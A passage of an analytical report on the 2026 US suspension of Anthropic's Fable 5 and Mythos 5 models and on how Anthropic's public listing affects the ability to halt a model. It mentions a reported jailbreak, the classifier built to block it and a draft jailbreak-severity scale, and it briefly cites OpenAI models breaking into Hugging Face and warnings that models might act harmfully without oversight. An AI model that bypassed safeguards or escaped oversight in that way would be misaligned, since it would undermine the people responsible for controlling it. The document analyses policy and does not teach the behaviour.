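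The administration was also unhappy with Anthropic before Amazon found anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may have settled a weeks-long argument inside the government.

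Critics suspected that the order stemmed from a grudge over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any link to the dispute.

### The terms of return

The suspension ended after Anthropic changed the product and made promises about later models. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content, to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes Fable 5 slightly less useful than before the suspension.

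According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three commitments by Anthropic, which were to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report any malicious activity it found. Anthropic's own list is more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas that matter to national security, it promised officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them. It also promised to share news of serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research.

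It is hard to say how much of what Anthropic committed to was new. The company had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and it describes the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Days before the letter, Amodei had also argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. The concessions used some staff time and computing power and made things somewhat less convenient for users, but unlike the Pentagon's demands, they did not require Anthropic to give up a principle.

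The government seems to have settled for less than it first wanted. According to press reports during the talks, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The final terms dealt with one known bypass technique.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. But the scale would not measure how dangerous the model would be if the next jailbreak went further, which was arguably what officials feared most about Fable 5.

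### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. To control a new technology, it normally publishes a rule and invites comments. An is-informed letter to a single company skips these steps, and the department does not make it public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

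Those letters concerned goods that crossed a border. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer travels. The order was lawful only if something in that exchange counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026) considers the three candidates in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written for the legal site Lawfare.

| What Anthropic might be exporting | Would this cover an ordinary foreign user? | Main difficulty |
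|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | They never leave Anthropic's servers |
| Particular answers | Only if the answer helps build or use a controlled item | Most answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking |
| Access to the running model | Yes | The rules have not traditionally covered remote software |

The weights are plainly technology, but controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

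The theory that the models' answers are exports is more promising for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and hacking tools can be controlled items. An answer that helps a foreigner build one could therefore be an export. To ban every answer on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. Whether it could show this depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

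On the third theory, Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such use, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. He concludes that the government had a "facially plausible" legal framework, meaning that its case deserved a hearing, not that it would win.

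*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. It could draw on the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, the day after Rozenshtein's article. The department had relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but its restrictions covered foreign nationals of every country. It had also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

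The essay's main argument is that chatting with Fable 5 does not "release" its technology, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if the technology is released to them. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

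The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software, which exists as source code that people can read and object code that computers run. An expert can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, but the deemed export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of copying a model through its answers probably doesn't make a chat a release either.

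Harvard Law Review also objects to Rozenshtein's theory about answers. It argues that the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone make. It adds that answers that do not exist yet are at most potential access. This is a good objection to the current letter, but a new one could address much of it by naming the dangerous kinds of output.

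Just Security's analysis, published before the letter became public, accepted that the power to send such letters is well established but objected that an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented in breadth. It also asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and it did not try to settle what counts as an export. Rozenshtein mainly questioned the facts and the lack of standards, while the Harvard essay questioned whether the regulations cover remote access at all.

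Two practising lawyers disagreed more sharply. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive, because export controls have long covered software and it is prudent to stop a dangerous export before arguing about it. That policy is sensible in an emergency, but it assumes there was an export to stop.

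### What a court could have reviewed

Legion LegalTech, an American startup and Anthropic customer, brought the first known challenge to the order when it sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

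The Act shields most export decisions from ordinary review, so a judge would probably not have considered whether the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify the order. But a judge could have decided whether remote access is an export and whether a rule about military intelligence in certain countries can cover a Canadian accountant, because both questions concern the department's authority. Legion also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from emergency economic controls, and a court could have considered whether the order restricted speech.

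The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was nothing left for an injunction to stop. Even a strong legal claim would have been of limited use to Anthropic in June. The company had waited several weeks for a first ruling in its dispute with the Pentagon that spring, and a similar wait would have lasted for most of the suspension.

### What the suspension cost

No figure for the cost of the suspension appears to have been published. Reuters reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the June order and warns of reputational harm from similar ones, but mentions no sum. The prospectus's warning of "material revenue losses" refers to the government's measures in February, not the June order.

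All 18 days of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic took in about $127 million a day from all its models, according to its quarterly accounts. That comes to roughly $2.3 billion over the 18 days, which is an upper limit on the revenue lost, because Fable 5 accounted for only part of it and many Fable 5 users went back to Opus 4.8.

Prices help estimate how much of its margin Anthropic kept. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reports that the new models cost $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus. A customer who switched to Opus and used the same number of tokens would have paid Anthropic half as much. If serving costs also halved, Anthropic kept half its margin on that customer. With the invented $0.9 billion a month from the earlier example, the loss over 18 days would be about $0.27 billion.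 It would be about $0.14 billion if Anthropic kept three quarters of its margin, and about $0.41 billion if it kept a quarter.

The real loss in June was probably towards the lower end or below it, because few customers had moved much work to Fable 5 in three days. Many subscribers had the model at no extra charge until 22 June, so Anthropic lost no immediate revenue from them unless they cancelled. However, Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with a newer version by September, so the suspension took up more than a fifth of Fable 5's roughly 12 weeks as the company's leading public model.

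Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the second quarter despite the suspension, then grew by a little under half in the third. Lost trust may have contributed to the slowdown, but Mowshowitz has other explanations, including Anthropic's policy of keeping data from customers' use of Fable for 30 days. Anthropic introduced the policy so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted in June that it had really hurt the company with customers. Some of the sales it lost later may therefore have been due to its safeguards rather than the suspension.

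There is little evidence on how many customers left. Axios' *Scoop* reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, but it gives no figures for how many switched or how many stayed away after 1 July. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", which counts everyone with access, whether or not they used it.

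Legion claimed that Fable 5 was integral to its platform even though the model had been public for only three days. According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*, the company said each day without the model disrupted its product and operations. As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to describe the harm in strong terms. But some software automatically adopts a supplier's latest model, as Greenberg Traurig notes, so a business can come to rely on a new one without deciding to. It can often return to the old model by changing a setting, although it may have to check that its work still meets legal and contractual requirements.

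The suspension also hurt people who defend computer systems. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost it for at least two weeks, and many foreign ones waited longer because the first approval covered only a set of US organisations. The harm from any attack they would otherwise have prevented counts towards *S*, the cost to society of stopping.

No study appears to have measured how the shares of Anthropic's partners reacted. The letter arrived on a Friday after US markets had closed, and before they reopened on Monday, Sacks had said publicly that the problem should be easy to resolve. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also so large that the effect of 18 days without one model would be hard to detect in their share prices.

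Anthropic had no public shares at the time, so the nearest substitute for a market price is a forecast of its value. FutureSearch kept its central estimate of the company's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. It also forecast Anthropic's value three months after a listing, cutting the low end of its range from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raising it to about $720 billion after the controls ended. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they suggest that the order had little effect on the likely outcome and mainly made a very bad one more plausible.

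Some of the wider harms may take years to appear. The order gave other countries a reason to seek alternatives, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it might also make AI companies less open with the government about their models. An AI company's partners may also hesitate to tell officials about a jailbreak they find in its model if everyone could lose access to the model as a result.

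### The vetting order and the delay of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order set up a framework for the government to vet the most powerful new models before release, if their developers agreed. It also provided for a clearinghouse where agencies and companies could share information about software vulnerabilities.

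The June letter made the voluntary system look less voluntary. Nolan reports that an official told Axios any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. No new law required this, but every developer had just seen that a model officials distrusted could be suspended.

OpenAI was the first to face the new arrangement. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to a Reuters report cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. From 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls this preview "government-mandated" and says OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models more widely in July. OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because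 it kept the best tools from businesses and cyber defenders. Both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions.

Delaying a model before launch is much less disruptive than recalling it, because no customer depends on it yet. If officials check models before release, they will less often have to choose between tolerating a danger and cutting off existing users. But officials can also easily delay a model for poor reasons, since few users will miss a model they have never used.

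### The harm avoided and the cost to those who decided

The suspension was worthwhile if *H*, the expected harm it avoided, exceeded *S*, its cost to society. If the 18 days cost $300 million and a serious attack using Fable 5 would have cost $10 billion, the suspension had to make such an attack more than three percentage points less likely. By Anthropic's account, it hardly changed the odds, because attackers could get the same help from other models. By the government's account, it bought time to repair the only barrier to a much more powerful system, and the improved safeguards kept reducing the risk after the model returned. Outsiders can't tell whether *H* exceeded *S*, because the evidence is secret and an interested party controls the tests.

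*D*, the part of the cost that fell on the decision-makers, is easier to judge, and it was low. Fable 5 was three days old, customers had an adequate substitute from Anthropic, and the company had no public shareholders to complain. Some officials may have gained from the order. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. If *D* was negative for officials like him, they had a selfish reason to stop the model even if stopping it did more harm than good, whereas officials dealing with a company that is too big to shut down have a selfish reason not to act.

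The order still shows that a government can stop the flagship model of a company worth nearly $1 trillion. Anthropic obeyed within five hours, although it had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. Its plans to list shares seem to have weakened its position. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* observed during the talks that the company would struggle to sell such a large offering while a key product was off the market.

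How willing the administration was to keep the model offline is less clear. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If so, *D* was rising each week. Officials may have lifted the controls because the new classifier satisfied them, or because they were less willing to have a long fight than their first demands implied. The fix came while the pressure was growing, so the outcome fits both explanations. Telling them apart would require a case in which a dangerous model had no fix in sight.

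Officials also never faced the loss of all of Anthropic's products. FutureSearch notes that the order did not cover the Opus and Sonnet models that powered Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product. Suspending every model would have cost Anthropic the full $127 million a day and left customers with no older Claude model to use instead.

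## What going public changes

Anthropic had no public shareholders when the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Since 19 November 2026, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy its shares, and bad news about a model can move their price within minutes. The argument's fourth premise is that this makes a model harder to stop. Whether that is true depends on who loses when the price falls and what they can do about it.

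### How a public offering works

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, the company usually begins by sending a confidential draft of its registration statement, the S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff check whether the draft tells investors what they need to know and send back questions, but they do not judge whether the company's products are safe. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company must then publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, a series of meetings where managers pitch the shares to large investors.

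During the road show, the company announces a price range and its banks collect orders. The company and the banks set the final price just before trading starts. After that, investors mostly buy shares from one another, and the company receives nothing from those trades. Staff and early investors usually have to wait before selling, often for 180 days, under an agreement called a lock-up.

A company going public is paid once for the new shares it sells, at a price set the evening before trading begins, so bad news costs it much more before the offering than after. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each. If a headline that evening had cut the price by 10%, the company would have received about $7.9 billion less. The same headline a week later would have cost shareholders 10% of their investment, but Anthropic would have kept all the money it had raised.

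A government has the most leverage over a company shortly before the company goes public. It may not need to ban a product, since announcing an investigation during the road show could be enough to make managers postpone the share sale. The harm from a delay depends on how badly the company needs the money. Anthropic had enough cash to wait months, though its staff and early investors would have been unhappy.

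The government's actions in 2026 did not prevent a successful offering. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in late May, a week before it filed its draft, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). It sold shares in November at a valuation about 55% higher, although part of the increase was cash raised in the offering. Nobody can tell how much higher the price would have been without the June order and the Pentagon dispute.

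### How China stopped Ant Group's offering

The clearest case of a state stopping a public offering is Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay. In late October 2020, Ant priced a joint listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong that would raise about $34 billion and value the company at about $313 billion. Individual investors bid for roughly $3 trillion of shares.

On 24 October, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai and accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 2 November, four regulators summoned Ma and two senior executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant funded only about 2% of the loans it arranged, so the rules threatened its most profitable business. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November,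 two days before trading was due to begin, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong sale.

Ant returned investors' money. In April 2021, regulators told it to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and six months later the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries about $1 billion. Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

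The timing made the decision much easier for officials. Most of the people who had bid for shares got their money back and lost only a hoped-for profit. If the same rules had come out a week later, millions of small investors would have owned shares whose price was collapsing. The main visible losers were shareholders in Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant. Alibaba's American shares fell about 8% on 3 November.

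The case doesn't show whether officials acted more from their real concern about risky lending or from a possible grudge against Ma. The state used the offering to change how the company did business without shutting it down, and Alipay kept working throughout. The limits on the SEC's powers would make this harder for an American government to copy.

China also acted against a company that had just listed. The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Within a week, Chinese regulators had opened a security review, barred Didi from signing up new users and told app stores to remove its app. Its shares fell almost 20% on the next trading day. Public shareholders did not deter the regulators, but many of those who lost money were foreigners with little influence in Beijing, because Didi had listed abroad.

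### OpenAI's postponed offering

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed an S-1 but might wait to list, because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. He called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO and said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on working with governments, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. On 29 September he said the company would not rush to list until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) reports.

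The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* gives an earlier and less flattering explanation. In June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing because Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion. His advisers were also worried about volatile markets and about SpaceX, whose shares had fallen from a high of $202 to $153 soon after it went public.

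Safety was probably not the original reason for the delay, since the report came out before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. It may have become a reason by September, when the company had paused some of its training. In November, OpenAI was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and still planned to list in 2027. That fits Altman's later explanation, although November was also a bad month for the stock market.

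OpenAI's comment in June partly supports the fourth premise, because the company expected more freedom as a private company. But the stock market still reacted to its setbacks while it was private. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by 13% in a day on news that the listing might be delayed.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares has to describe anything that could seriously reduce their value. Nolan (2026) found in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing to such risks. Three of them directly concern whether someone might stop a model.

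The first risk is another government order. Anthropic described the June suspension and said similar actions could follow, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

Anthropic also warned that its views on AI safety could lead to investigations, worse treatment in government contracts, or enforcement that similar rivals don't face, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company still expects to keep speaking out about AI policy. Unlike an order based on evidence that a model is dangerous, this risk might remain even if Anthropic changed the model.

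The gravest warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic said its own models might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement, and that it may become harder to measure whether they are behaving as intended. It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Trout estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion, which supports that concern.

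These warnings are poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks each event is, because lawyers list remote risks too. Their main legal use is to protect the company. If Anthropic suspends a model next year, a shareholder will struggle to claim that it gave no warning. The protection is weaker if a company describes an event that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on that ground. Anthropic avoided the problem by describing the June order as well as the chance of another.

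### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic filed its draft on 1 June, published the S-1 on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November. The price was $83, above the initial range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion, Hindustan Times reports. The rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of theirs. Seven technology companies, including Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

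The price then moved sharply in both directions.

| Date | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Anthropic sets the offering price |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day's close, after opening at $111.50 |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price so far |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Last close before the training delay |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Anthropic announces the training delay |
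| 4 December | $126.00 | Record close |

The first-day close comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and most of the later prices are from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site. Valuations vary because some include employees' options and restricted shares. With these included, the offering price implied $1.5 trillion. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) used a narrower count to reach $1.62 trillion at a share price of $121.04. On that count, the offering price implied about $1.1 trillion.

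Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, which is the best evidence so far of how public investors react when the company delays or withholds a model. That day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. It moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects that included alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

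*Anthropic Aktie* says investors took the delay as a sign of strength. But on the same day, the index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes, which forces some funds to buy the shares, and an analyst forecast strong revenue growth. One day's trading isn't enough to separate these effects. The rise does show that the share price doesn't have to collapse after such a delay, even 11 days after a listing.

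Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence about whether it would withdraw a model, because every current model stayed on sale and the company lost no existing revenue. The delay does count against Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did, because Anthropic delayed its next model alone five weeks after the filing. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

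### What the new money is for

The cash from a listing makes a halt easier to survive. The money Anthropic held at the end of September would have lasted a little over 14 months without any sales, based on the earlier estimate of its costs and compute payments. Adding the roughly $105 billion from the offering and the private sale extends this to about 23 months, assuming that suppliers don't demand early payment. With that much cash, the board could suspend one model, or even all of them, for a few months without the company running out of money.

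The money will protect Anthropic only until the company spends it, and Anthropic raised it largely because it expects to need far more computing power. Listing also makes borrowing easier. Amodei told CNBC that the company would like to use debt at some point and that he hoped it would eventually earn an investment-grade credit rating, which agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can sue a company that misses a payment. If Anthropic spends the new cash on chips and then borrows against future sales, a suspension could be harder to survive in 2029 than in 2026.

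### A 5% fall in the share price

Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and its shares fall by 5% on news that it has suspended a model. Shareholders lose $75 billion on paper, but the drop does not change how much cash the company has. The cash cost of the suspension is the lost margin, estimated earlier at $0.14 billion to $0.41 billion for 18 days without a leading model.

The fall could be hundreds of times larger than the lost margin because a share price reflects expected profits for many years. Investors might conclude that suspension orders will become more common or that customers will trust the company less. If they thought the suspension had raised the chance of losing half the company's value by ten percentage points, a 5% fall would be reasonable. They might also be overreacting.

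People who owned shares before the offering would bear most of the $75 billion loss. Buyers of the 980 million shares in the offering would lose about $4.1 billion if they still held them. Amodei would lose about $1 billion, based on the shareholding reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But he and the other founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

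A lower share price would also mean Anthropic had to issue more shares in future. To raise $10 billion, it would need to issue about 120 million shares at $83 each, or about 127 million after a 5% fall. It would also have to give employees more shares to keep their pay at the same value.

A headline about $75 billion could add a good deal to *D*, the decision-maker's own cost, because it is easier to understand than an estimate of the harm avoided. The figure doesn't measure *S*, the cost to society, since rivals would gain some of the profit that Anthropic lost.

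Even so, a 5% fall might not attract much notice. Between the close on 19 November and the low six days later, Anthropic's shares lost 24% without any suspension. The price moved by more than 4% on four of the five trading days from 30 November. Unless a suspension caused a much larger fall, officials and managers could plausibly blame the market.

### What shareholders can sue over

Fear of shareholder lawsuits could make directors hesitate to withdraw a profitable model. But under Delaware's business judgment rule, judges generally do not second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest and acted in good faith, even if their decision lost a great deal of money.

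The rule has limits in an ordinary company. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled that the founders of Craigslist, a classified-ads website, could not use a takeover defence to protect a policy of serving the community instead of shareholders. Directors of an ordinary AI company who withdrew a model would therefore be wise to explain how the withdrawal helped the company in the long run, for example by avoiding lawsuits.

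Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors need not rely on that explanation. Delaware law requires the board of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. The law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest for this purpose.

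The law also limits who can sue over the balance. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic at $126 a share, the threshold is about 15,900 shares. Any large fund could meet it, but a small investor would need to join with others.

These rules allow directors to withdraw a dangerous model but don't require it. Directors owe the public no duty that a user or victim could enforce in court. A board that weighed the interests properly and kept a risky but useful model on sale would have much the same protection as one that withdrew it.

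Lawsuits could also push directors towards stopping. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders accused the board of failing to oversee safety. A Delaware judge let the claim proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Anthropic's directors could face a similar claim if they ignored clear warnings about a model. Doing nothing would probably put them in more legal danger than withdrawing the model as a precaution.

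Federal law adds a similar pressure. Buyers in an offering can recover losses if the S-1 contained a material misstatement, even an honest one. At Anthropic's low of $73.85, buyers had lost $9.15 a share, so the maximum claim on the whole offering would have been about $9 billion. The company could reduce this by proving that something else caused the fall. Hiding a known danger to keep a model on sale could be a misstatement, although withdrawing the model is not. A drawback is that managers may avoid commissioning research whose results they would have to disclose.

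### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders who lose a lawsuit, or never bring one, can normally still vote against the directors. Anthropic's share structure mostly takes away that power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the company's five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
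| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

Classes E, F and T carry no right to profits. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic through other shares, but their 50.1% of the vote doesn't depend on keeping those shares. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can outvote all public investors combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic told investors that the structure could make a hostile takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

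The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. It cannot order the company to withdraw a model, and it cannot dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them. A board majority could then instruct or dismiss him. This process could work against a danger that develops over months, but it is probably too slow for an emergency.

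Mowshowitz is sceptical for two other reasons. On his reading of the S-1, the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

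The founders' control therefore protects both cautious and reckless decisions from shareholder pressure, so it is only as good a safeguard as the founders' judgment. If most of them leave and their Class F share disappears, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. That would make it harder for investors to replace the board in a single year, though the trust would still choose a majority of it.

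### Public investors and employees

Common Dreams predicted that pension and index funds would fight any slowdown once they owned Anthropic's shares, and they now own some. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. According to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, which many funds track, on 21 December.

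The shares in the offering made up only 5% to 7% of the company, depending on how one counts. Public ownership will grow as lock-ups end and earlier investors sell. *Anthropic Aktie* warns that the first important lock-up date is 15 December, less than four weeks after trading began.

Most small investors will have little reason to campaign against a suspension. Suppose someone has $50,000 in an index fund and Anthropic makes up 2% of it. A 5% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost that person $50, and the fund probably also owns rivals that would gain customers. It also owns shares in airlines, banks and hospitals that a serious AI accident could damage, so its investors could be better off if Anthropic suspended the model.

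Politicians may still worry about these small losses combined, particularly if the wider market is falling. US share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and an official who suspended a leading model in such a week could expect some of the blame for any further fall. There is no public evidence yet that an official has held back for this reason. Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk even though its share price was falling, but he was only defending an existing decision.

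Employees probably have more influence than small investors, because managers need them to stay and many own enough shares for a fall in the price to hurt them badly. Owning shares could make staff less willing to recommend withdrawing a model. It could also make them bolder, since someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to resign in protest. Staff had the same financial interest before the listing, but they can now check its value every day and, after the lock-up, sell their shares.

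Anthropic will soon have to explain its results to shareholders every quarter. A suspension late in a quarter could make it miss a forecast, so managers might be tempted to wait a few weeks. The founders can't lose a shareholder vote over a bad quarter, but they could still lose employees and find it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic had not reported any results as a listed company by early December, so there is no record yet of how its managers respond to that pressure.

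### Amodei's pledge

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. He said the money from the offering strengthened the company's resolve.

The promise is hard to enforce. Judges usually treat such statements as too vague for investors to sue over, and Amodei did not name any test result that would require Anthropic to stop. In February 2026, the company dropped an earlier, more specific commitment to pause if it could not control its models.

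The delay announced on 30 November was a modest first test, and Anthropic passed it. Amodei called the company's delays in launching models "costly", yet he chose another one when no government order or particular incident had prompted it. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The delay therefore also helped Anthropic's reputation, and the share price rose.

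Business pressure would be much stronger if Anthropic found a dangerous fault in its best-selling model just before the end of a quarter. To keep the pledge, it would have to suspend the model and accept lower sales, a falling share price and angry employees. Outsiders would need to know when managers learned of the fault, because a company could wait three months to withdraw a model and still claim to have put safety first.

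Officials might demand that Anthropic remove safeguards, as the Pentagon did, or ask it to keep a troubled model running because the military needed it or the stock market was shaky. Refusing the second request would be the clearer test, because Anthropic would be stopping its own product against the wishes of the government and most of its shareholders.

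## When economic dependence has held governments back

A government that can stop an AI company may still decide that doing so would destroy too many jobs or lose too many votes. Governments have faced the same choice with banks, aircraft makers and power companies, and have sometimes acted despite the damage.

### How business can sway officials without lobbying

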